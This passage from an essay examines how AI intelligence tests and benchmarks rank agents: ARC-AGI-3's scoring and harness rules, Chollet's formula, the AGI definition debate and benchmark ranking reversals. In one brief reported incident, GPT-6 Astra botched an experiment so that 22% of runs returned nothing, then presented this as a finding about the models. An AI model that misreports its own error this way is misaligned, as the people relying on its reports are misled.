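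Alexander and colleagues reported the opposite result in the first version of their paper, where standard learners quickly learned to take one box. The results differ because the predictors use different information. Alexander and colleagues' environment runs an identically trained copy of the agent with the same random numbers, so its predictions match even the agent's random experiments. Whenever the agent tries one box, that box is full. Bell and colleagues' predictor uses only the agent's probabilities, so an unusual choice doesn't change what is in the box. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for AI, since someone with an agent's source code might know its probabilities without knowing each random choice.

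Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death knows the probability that it will choose each one. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it keeps changing its policy. Learners whose probabilities change more gradually with their estimates can settle on the right mixture in a similar problem if they reduce their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which even these learners almost surely never settle.

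Bell and colleagues also tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds and the opponent chooses its moves with the agent's own probabilities. The learners swung between the three moves, and for one type of learner the swings grew longer over time. How often that learner appeared to play rock would therefore depend on when the tester stopped measuring. Bell and colleagues believe that the learner never settles, but have not proved it.

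Evaluating whole policies instead of single actions avoids some of these failures. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculates the expected reward of each candidate policy, including the policy's effect on the prediction, and chooses the best. When the opaque box contains 10 if full and the other box contains 1, the agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, which is optimal. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners had to learn from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would learn better than they did if it lacked this information.

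### Whether to include such environments

There are good reasons to leave extended environments out of a general test. Many of them need access to the agent's program, and some reward behaviour that seems to have no practical use, such as acting as if the history had happened in reverse. An agent may also succeed by making its copies easy to predict. The test also requires agents whose identically trained copies act identically, so Alexander and colleagues had to modify standard learners before running them.

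But leaving out every environment that responds to an agent's policy favours agents that never consider how others predict them. Bell and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which a self-driving car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which to expect, careful driving might look best. Once many cars are known to drive carefully, though, people cut in front of them more often, which the experiment would not have shown. Similarly, people avoid clicking on a cat video because they know it will fill their recommendations with cats.

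Copies of agents also occur because several AI agents may run on the same base model, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out. The paper proposes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, and so can learn that similar agents act alike. It also proves that if we weight whole worlds, including the agent, by simplicity, the agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings. This is because a world with similar agents takes less code to describe. Someone who accepts simplicity weights therefore has a reason to treat the agent as related to its environment, although the theorem doesn't show that the connection is strong.

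Extended environments may also help with a problem in the earlier intelligence tests, which gave almost no weight to environments containing other sophisticated agents because those agents' programs are long. Alexander and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent must decide when to feed a baby, which is played by a copy of the agent. The environment's own program stays short however complex the agent is. But agents with different designs then face different partners. For example, a Q-learning agent has a Q-learning baby and a PPO agent has a PPO baby, so if one scores higher, it could be because it is a better parent or because its baby is easier to care for.

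The everyday examples support some extended environments more than others. Drivers and users respond to what an agent tends to do in situations that arise, not to what it would do after an impossible history. An ordinary test could reproduce part of this by treating a fleet of cars as one agent and letting simulated drivers learn from its record. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to depend only partly on the agent's policy.

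A tester who leaves these environments out assumes that the agent will rarely meet predictors or copies of itself, or that they will make little difference. That is reasonable for a mail sorter, but less so for a self-driving car. A tester who includes them has to decide how common they are. Suppose some tests use the Tempting Button and the rest use an ordinary button, with the same rewards for pushing or not pushing but no reward or penalty when there is no button. In the ordinary tests, an agent that always pushes averages 0.25 and one that never pushes averages −0.25. If s is the share of Tempting Button tests, the agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75s overall, and the agent that never pushes averages the negative of that. The agent that always pushes therefore scores higher only if s is below one third. The tester also has to decide what the simulation can foresee, since that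 determined whether the learners in Newcomb's problem took one box or two.

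## Human abilities as the yardstick

Nobody knows how common predictors or copies are among all possible environments, but evaluators can fairly easily find out what people do. Many therefore take their test environments from human tasks, a choice they can justify without referring to the agents they are ranking. But people devised these tasks for human minds, and a test that measures people well can give misleading results for an agent built differently.

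### A student program that passed IQ tests

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported that a small computer program had scored above the human average of 100 on some standard IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program as a third-year undergraduate project with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could continue number series such as 7, 10, 13, 16 by checking for a few standard patterns, and it could find a beginning or ending that completed several words. For most other kinds of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing.

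Psychologists use the few kinds of task in an IQ test to estimate abilities that the test doesn't cover. This works because people who are good at continuing number series also tend to be good at many other things. But the student program could continue the series and do almost nothing else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that correlations found in one population needn't hold in another. Simple programs can complete a series, yet computers of the time were bad at reading distorted letters, which is presumably a much poorer indicator of general ability among people.

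Difficulty ratings don't carry over from people to machines either. Psychologists can measure a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, but a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the hard ones. Recalibrating the test on machines would require a representative population of machines, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that there isn't one. Deriving difficulty mathematically did not solve the problem, since the student program also slightly outscored people on the C-test, whose letter puzzles are graded by program length.

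The psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers in 2011 to have their systems take a specially designed set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that psychologists could find questions that an average person would get right and an AI system would get wrong. But they compared such a set to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The psychologists would have to replace the questions whenever machines caught up, and would be choosing them for how well they separated people from current machines rather than for how well they measured intelligence.

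### Scoring how an agent learns

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that would give the student program little credit. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In outline, each task contributes

value × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to an agent's score, which is an average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are what the agent already knows about the task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the agent learned from. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the skill.

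For example, suppose two agents reach the same skill at a new game, and the value and generalisation difficulty are both 1. The first starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and needs 4 units of experience, so it scores 1/5. The second starts with 7 units of knowledge and needs 1 unit of experience, so it scores 1/8. The second agent learned faster but ranks lower, because its starting knowledge counts against it. The student program would also rank low, because its author had supplied nearly all its knowledge of number series.

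Chollet's formula needs measurements that nobody can make exactly, because he defines priors and experience using the lengths of shortest programs. Those lengths also depend on a reference machine. The evaluator must then choose the range of tasks and their values. Chollet chose human tasks and acknowledged that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which fixes priors in advance so that they don't have to be measured. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to require only "Core Knowledge", a set of basic concepts that some psychologists think people have from infancy. In the latest version of the test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), these concepts cover persistent objects,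 basic geometry, simple physics, and things that act with a purpose. The designers leave out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

There would be no need to correct for these priors if every agent had exactly the same ones, but people are the only test takers we can assume have them. A machine that starts with less must learn about objects during the test and gets no credit for this extra learning, while one that starts with more has an advantage that the score doesn't correct for.

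*ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the previous version of the puzzles, which represents colours as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It believes developers trained models on so many similar puzzles, deliberately or not, that the models had little need to adapt to new ones. Chollet's formula includes this kind of experience, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

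### Games chosen because people can solve them

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that it can test adaptation to new problems.

The designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried it completed every level on their first attempt. They revised games that people found too hard. This process excluded any game that machines could play but people couldn't, and it is why the foundation can say that people can solve 100% of the games.

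This selection suits the foundation's stated aim of measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level ability. The foundation releases new versions as the gap closes, much like the repeated revisions that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared to CAPTCHAs. The results can show whether machines still lack some human abilities, but not whether people or machines are more capable overall, because the test leaves out what only machines can do.

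The designers also tried to stop similar games from getting extra weight. They checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, they considered the games probably too similar.

### Counting actions

An agent's score on a level is (h/a)², capped at 115%, where h is the human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent gets zero for any level it doesn't complete. Later levels count more, and in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. A game's score can't exceed 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

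Reasoning, tool calls and internal retries don't count as actions under this rule. This helps agents that think for a long time before they move, and penalises agents that learn by trying many moves. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition were of the second kind. One trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and the other built a map of the game states it had visited.

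The foundation prefers to count actions because this allows a direct comparison between people and machines, and because unnecessary actions can be risky in the real world. A comparison based on cost would look very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best runs cost about $19,000 or $26,000, depending on the harness. That is roughly $340 to $475 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

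Squaring the ratio can also change a ranking. Suppose agent P matches the human baseline on one level and takes three times as many actions on another, while agent Q takes 1.4 times the baseline on both. If the levels have equal weight, Q leads by 0.71 to 0.67 without squaring, but P leads by 0.56 to 0.51 with squaring. The foundation squares the ratio to distinguish near-human play from wasteful play, but in this example squaring favours the more uneven agent.

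Evaluators also have to choose which human sets the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation originally used the second-best player on each level. It later switched to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could produce a baseline that was hard to match. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

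The median includes only people who completed the level. On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts. Completion ranged from all ten players on one game to two of 14 on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. An agent that scores 60% is therefore well below the benchmark's human standard but probably above the average tester.

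### What an agent may remember

Under its original rules, the foundation gave every model the same short instructions and no special harness. It wanted to measure the model's general ability rather than the cleverness of people who had studied the games. In an early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that harnesses made for particular games did not produce general improvements.

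This rule favoured features that a developer had built into its own service over those that outside researchers added. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a model might use tools behind its API (the interface through which other programs use it) without the testers seeing them. Under these rules, the best model at release was Opus 4.6, with 0.5%.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the supposedly neutral setup was holding its models back. The testing software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two standard settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

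Human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the original setup withheld something people had. Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, unlike harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs.

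The headline comparison also used scores from different sets of games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported an official score of 30.2% for that model on private games, while OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public ones, so the two scores don't show which model was better.

ARC Prize now allows two kinds of harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the private games show how much this matters:

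| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness favours models that write useful notes for themselves, while the Provider Adapter favours those whose developers have built good memory systems. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison, and thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed with it. That is a reasonable demand, but the Standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning. The Provider Adapter comes closer to giving each design an equal opportunity, but it tests them under different conditions.

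The format in which agents see the games may matter too. People saw coloured pictures, while OpenAI's models received each screen as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, determines results on the benchmark. The foundation had earlier rejected the idea that the format held models back, because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. That result shows that the model could cope with the format when it had the right strategy, but it doesn't rule out that the format hurt its performance on other games.

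By November 2026, the best models scored nearly perfectly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, and the most recent DeepSeek model scored 5.81%. The table does not list the harness used for each score, so some of the larger gaps could reflect the harness as well as the model.

The test is no longer much use for ranking the leading agents. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because of the caps, an agent that needs half as many actions as people and one that needs a tenth as many both get 100%.

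### Ten abilities or hours of work

Other evaluators compare AI with a broader range of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides human cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and speed, and gives each a weight of 10%.

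Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how psychologists divide up the mind. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory counts for 30% and mathematics for 10%. Suppose one agent gets full marks on everything except memory, where it gets nothing, and another gets 80% on everything. The second wins by 80% to 70%. If the three kinds of memory were combined into one ability, and the resulting eight were weighted equally, the first would win by 87.5% to 80%. The scale also gives no extra credit for being far better than people at mathematics, so it favours agents whose strengths are distributed like ours.

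The research group METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures, with task length on a logarithmic scale. Going from a four-minute task to an eight-minute one therefore counts as much as going from four hours to eight.

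This scale assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. Multiplying two very long numbers by hand can take a person an hour, but a computer does it instantly, so a test full of such problems would give a calculator a long time horizon even though it can do almost nothing else. A person can also read a distorted word in a second, which the computers of 2012 often couldn't do. METR's suite consists of software tasks, so its time horizon is best understood as a measure of software work. Judging success can also be difficult, and METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

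### Whether human intelligence is general

People who use these scales often assume that human intelligence is general, and that machines become general by matching it. Yann LeCun rejected this assumption in the public dispute of December 2025. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, develops the argument. It holds that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see what we are unable to do.

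One of their arguments is that AI that is general over everything computable isn't feasible because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no method is best on every problem. This counts against a claim that a system can do well on all possible problems, but it doesn't show that people are narrow in the world they live in, where problems have structure.

Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. He argued that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

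The distinction is a good answer to the no-free-lunch argument, but it shows little about real people. An ordinary laptop could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but that doesn't make it good at learning. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are general in Hassabis's sense, their real limits on time, memory and attention mean they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

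This is true, but it applies equally to machines. Most possible problems have no pattern that a person or a machine could learn, so this limit is no reason to call people more specialised than computers.

Goldfeder and colleagues' chess example is more persuasive. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The example is a strong objection to treating human performance as the top of a scale, as the caps in ARC-AGI-3 do. It is weaker evidence that people are narrow, since someone can be fairly good at many tasks without being the best at any.

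Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones, because a system with limited capacity does better if it devotes all of it to one task. They cite AlphaFold, which was designed to predict the shapes of proteins. But they accept that learning several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, so whether a specialist does better depends on the tasks.

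Both sides agree that people can learn a wide range of skills, and disagree mainly about whether to call this "general". Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Human ability would no longer be the upper limit, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open. Two evaluators with different ideas of usefulness could rank the same agents differently.

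### Naming the tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, their weights, a way of scoring performance, and limits on resources such as computing time. One of the requirements in his definition of AGI is breadth, which means reaching a minimum score on all but a small share of the tasks, measured by weight.

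His first theorem shows that an agent can count as AGI under one set of weights and not under another, so the mail sorters' problem applies to pass marks as well as rankings. The proof takes an agent that does better on one task than on a second and sets the passing score between its two results. The agent then passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second.

Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can make an agent lose its status, but his proof works only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose the agent may fail on up to 10% of the tasks by weight and currently fails on none of the weighted tasks. Moving 5% of the weight to a task it can't do leaves it within the limit. A small change can be enough if the agent is already near the limit. At a failure rate of 9.9%, moving slightly more than 0.1% of the weight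 from tasks it passes to one it fails would disqualify it.

Majumdar also proves that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get under any choice of weights is its score on its worst task. He concludes that no claim of AGI can be independent of the weights. But the theorem also implies that an agent that reaches the required average score on every task will reach it whatever the weights are. So an evaluator always has to name the tasks, but needs to settle the weights only if the agent falls short on some of them.

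Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it meets his definition. This rules out a perfect automatic test for generality, but evaluators can still estimate how well an agent does on a specified set of tasks by testing it on a random sample of them.

Majumdar finds "what humans can do" too vague a description of the tasks, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. The evaluators in this section deal with this by choosing particular people. The ARC Prize Foundation uses members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco, and counts only those who complete a level. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and METR uses the working time of people doing software tasks. Each choice makes "human-level" more definite, but an agent can reach that level on one scale and fall well short on another.

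## How far rankings change when the tasks change

The theorems in earlier sections prove that a ranking can depend on the tasks, but they don't show how often this happens with real agents. Researchers can measure this by taking a benchmark that many agents have completed, dropping some of its tasks and ranking the agents again. The agent in first place often changes, but strong agents usually stay ahead of much weaker ones. Language models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others.

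### Atari games and the choice of average

In the 2010s, Atari video games became a standard test for learning algorithms. Each game counts points in its own way, so researchers usually convert the points to a human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human tester:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the agent 1,700. The agent's score is then 150%. If the tester had earned only 700 points, the agent's score would have been 300%, so one human tester's skill affects how much a game contributes to the average.

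*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that a few games dominate the mean, such as Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude higher than people. Many researchers therefore report the median, which can reverse a ranking. If agent P scores 50% on four games and 5,000% on a fifth, and agent Q scores 100% on all five, P wins on the mean by 1,040% to 100% and Q wins on the median by 100% to 50%. The median can also mislead, because an agent that scores 0% on two of the games and 110% on the other three would beat Q. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended a compromise, the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. They also warned that researchers who train each algorithm only a few times per game can mistake luck for a better method.

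Dehghani and colleagues compared the rankings of seven algorithms on 46 Atari games. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half of all pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the ranking on a single game and the ranking by median score averaged about 0.49, so the two rankings typically disagreed on about one pair of algorithms in four. The average was slightly higher, about 0.54, on nine simulated control tasks.

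The rules for running the games matter as well as the choice of games. An Atari game normally plays out identically if the player makes the same moves, so an algorithm can succeed by memorising one good sequence of moves. In 2018 Machado and colleagues proposed making the game sometimes repeat the player's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. This change hurt Brute, an algorithm that relies on memorised sequences, much more than it hurt algorithms that react to the screen.

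### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues found similar reversals outside video games. They ranked about 55 models by their results on every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three places. Many of the models were variants of the same basic network, so small differences in score may have been enough to reorder them.

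They also examined a visual benchmark with 19 tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, images from specialist equipment such as satellites, and questions about the structure of a scene. Of the 32 models tested, a different one came first in each category. Two tasks used the same pictures, which gave those pictures extra weight, and the models' ranking on one of these tasks was negatively correlated with their overall ranking.

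On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list separately. Leaving out one task moved a second model into first place, and leaving out a different task moved a third model there. An average score favors models that do well across all the tasks, which a user with one specific job may not need.

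Dehghani and colleagues also argue that a benchmark can favour a whole type of design, not just one model over similar ones. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This suits Transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they can compare every word in one text with every word in the other. If GLUE had used other equally practical tasks, researchers might have put more effort into convolutional networks, which process nearby words together. This remains a conjecture, because nobody can rerun that history. But researchers tend to improve the designs that are already winning, so an early advantage from the choice of tasks could grow.

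The newer *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) distinguishes between task selections that change the winner by chance and those chosen deliberately to do so. It compares learning algorithms on continuous control, where an agent sets quantities such as the force on a robot's joint. With selections of 10 to 15 test problems, about as many as in earlier studies, the winner differed from the full benchmark's winner roughly 20–25% of the time. Larger selections were more stable, but a moderate random search could still find selections that put different algorithms first, even at the size of an earlier study's entire benchmark. A reader who sees only the final list of tasks can't tell whether someone searched for it.

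### Two leading models in late 2026

Epoch AI compares language models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 170 should score 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models therefore don't all have to take the same benchmarks, and taking a hard one doesn't lower a model's estimated capability. The estimates can change as new results are added. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell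 and Stewart, 2026) gives 169 and 166.

By November, newer versions of both models led the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. According to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the gap was much wider on real work tasks from Epoch's own staff, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. Graders marked the work by hand against the standard expected of employees, and none of the six models tested fully met it on any task.

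Epoch introduced this kind of test in October. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, meaning their work met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

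Eleven tasks are a small sample. If the tasks count equally, a 17-point gap in the average amounts to less than two complete tasks, so two unlucky attempts could produce most of it. But hand grading can reveal faults that an automatic test would miss. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra presented this as a finding about the models.

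The selection of tasks may also have affected the October tie. Hong and colleagues removed a task that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. This is sensible for tracking what AI still can't do, but it removes a success from Fable's record. If Fable had scored 100% on a twelfth task and Astra 0%, Fable would have led by about 68% to 60%. (Astra may well have been able to make the chart too, in which case the tie would have survived.)

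Whether an evaluation gives partial credit can also decide a ranking. Suppose agent P meets 80% of the checklist on each of ten tasks, while agent Q meets 100% on four and 40% on the other six. P has the higher average, 80% to 64%, but an employer who accepts only finished work gets four usable results from Q and none from P. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. It measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges consider an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

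*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 and other models on 206 tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, finance, biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they want to track work where the most advanced models will have the greatest impact. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Neither their reason nor Epoch's reason for testing its own work refers to which model wins. So two defensible choices of tasks, made for different purposes, gave different winners.

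Two tests with the same stated purpose can also disagree. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, has made an extended version. Mercor describes it as covering 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy, and gives these scores for five models:

| Model | Original GDPval | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
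| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 moves from last place to first. Developers may have trained some models on material resembling the original tasks, which are public, or the extension may demand somewhat different skills. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. In both versions the five models are within eight points of one another, so their order can change without a large shift in scores.

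An index's ranking can also change when its makers update it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised the tests, weights and grading of its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026, a day after GPT-6 Astra came out. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the old version, and both models scored 53 on the new one. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that Fable 5.1 was still ahead. Both accounts would be right if Fable 5.1's remaining lead disappeared when the scores were rounded to whole numbers.

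### Why scores on different benchmarks agree

All these reversals involve models of similar strength. Rankings are much more stable when the comparison covers a wider range of models. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that a single index works because benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across apparently different fields. The index was also highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon until models became too good for METR's tasks.

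Specialised versions of the index show the same pattern. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on the general index and at 171 on the cybersecurity version. The best model with publicly available weights, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, ahead of GPT-5.4, released in March, and just behind GPT-5.5, released in April. A user who picked from a leading developer's latest generation of models would usually get one of the better models on either index, though some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

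Statisticians describe such agreement with a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. In the simplest version, a model's score on each benchmark is its general capability plus a part specific to that benchmark. Suppose the specific parts vary independently between models and benchmarks, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If model A has 10 points more general capability than model B, B will outscore A on about 8% of benchmarks. If A's lead is 2 points, B will outscore it on about 39%. Averaging over ten benchmarks cancels out some of the specific parts, but B would still come first about 19% of the time when A's lead is 2 points.

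This simple model can explain both the strong correlations and the frequent changes of winner. If the models' general capabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

But if we keep only the best models, and their general capabilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation falls to 4/29, or about 0.14. Each benchmark is just as sensitive to general capability as before, but the models differ less in it. A high correlation among models of all sizes and ages is therefore good evidence that a recent model beats an old one, but it is little evidence of which of two leading models is better.

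The calculation also assumes that the specific parts are independent, so that they cancel out in an average. If all ten benchmarks tested programming, a model with a special strength in programming would benefit on every one. Adding more programming tests would then make its lead look more secure without making the comparison fairer.

Benchmark scores may also depend on more than one factor. Epoch AI (2025) has discussed a "Claudiness" factor, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same general capability could differ on a second factor, and their ranking would then change with how much each benchmark depends on it. This could explain some of Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch's staff tasks, but one comparison isn't enough to show that it does.

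### Whether the factor would apply to a different design

The scores may rise together because language models have some underlying general ability, comparable to what IQ measures in people. Another explanation, which Epoch AI also considers possible, is that developers make sure each new model improves in many fields, for instance by buying training data for each field separately. This would produce the same correlations without any common ability, and the correlations would then depend on developers' priorities. A developer with less money might concentrate on programming and neglect other valuable work, and its models would then do better on an index full of programming tests than on most jobs.

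Under either explanation, the general factor describes the models and tasks used to calculate it. Nearly all the models are large Transformers trained to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Even if reading and programming improve together in these models, they may not in an agent that learned another way. The student program that passed IQ tests lacked most of the abilities that accompany such scores in people. A conventional chess engine can't take most of the benchmarks in the index, and adding more language models to the calculation wouldn't show where to place it in the index.

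*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that a change in the population of agents matters. The study looked for small sets of tasks that rank agents in nearly the same order as a full benchmark. One method picked the tasks that best reproduced the order in existing results. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.99 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. But its worst results were 0.48 on a benchmark of scientific programming and 0.56 on one of web browsing, because tasks chosen to fit one population of agents could fail when the population changed.

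A simpler method picked tasks of intermediate difficulty. Its correlation stayed above 0.87 in every case except the scientific programming benchmark, which had only a handful of such tasks. These results show that a well-chosen part of a benchmark can replace the whole and rank new agents at lower cost, but they don't show that the whole benchmark ranks different designs fairly. All the agents in the study were of broadly the same kind, so the changes in the agent population were probably much smaller than a change from language models to some new architecture.

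Lanctot and colleagues tried different voting rules on Atari results, and the one program whose ranking depended on the rule came from a different family of methods, which hints at the same problem. To show that a general factor covers unlike agents, a designer would need to include such agents before calculating the factor and check whether their scores on some tasks predict their scores on the rest.

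### Profiles instead of a single number

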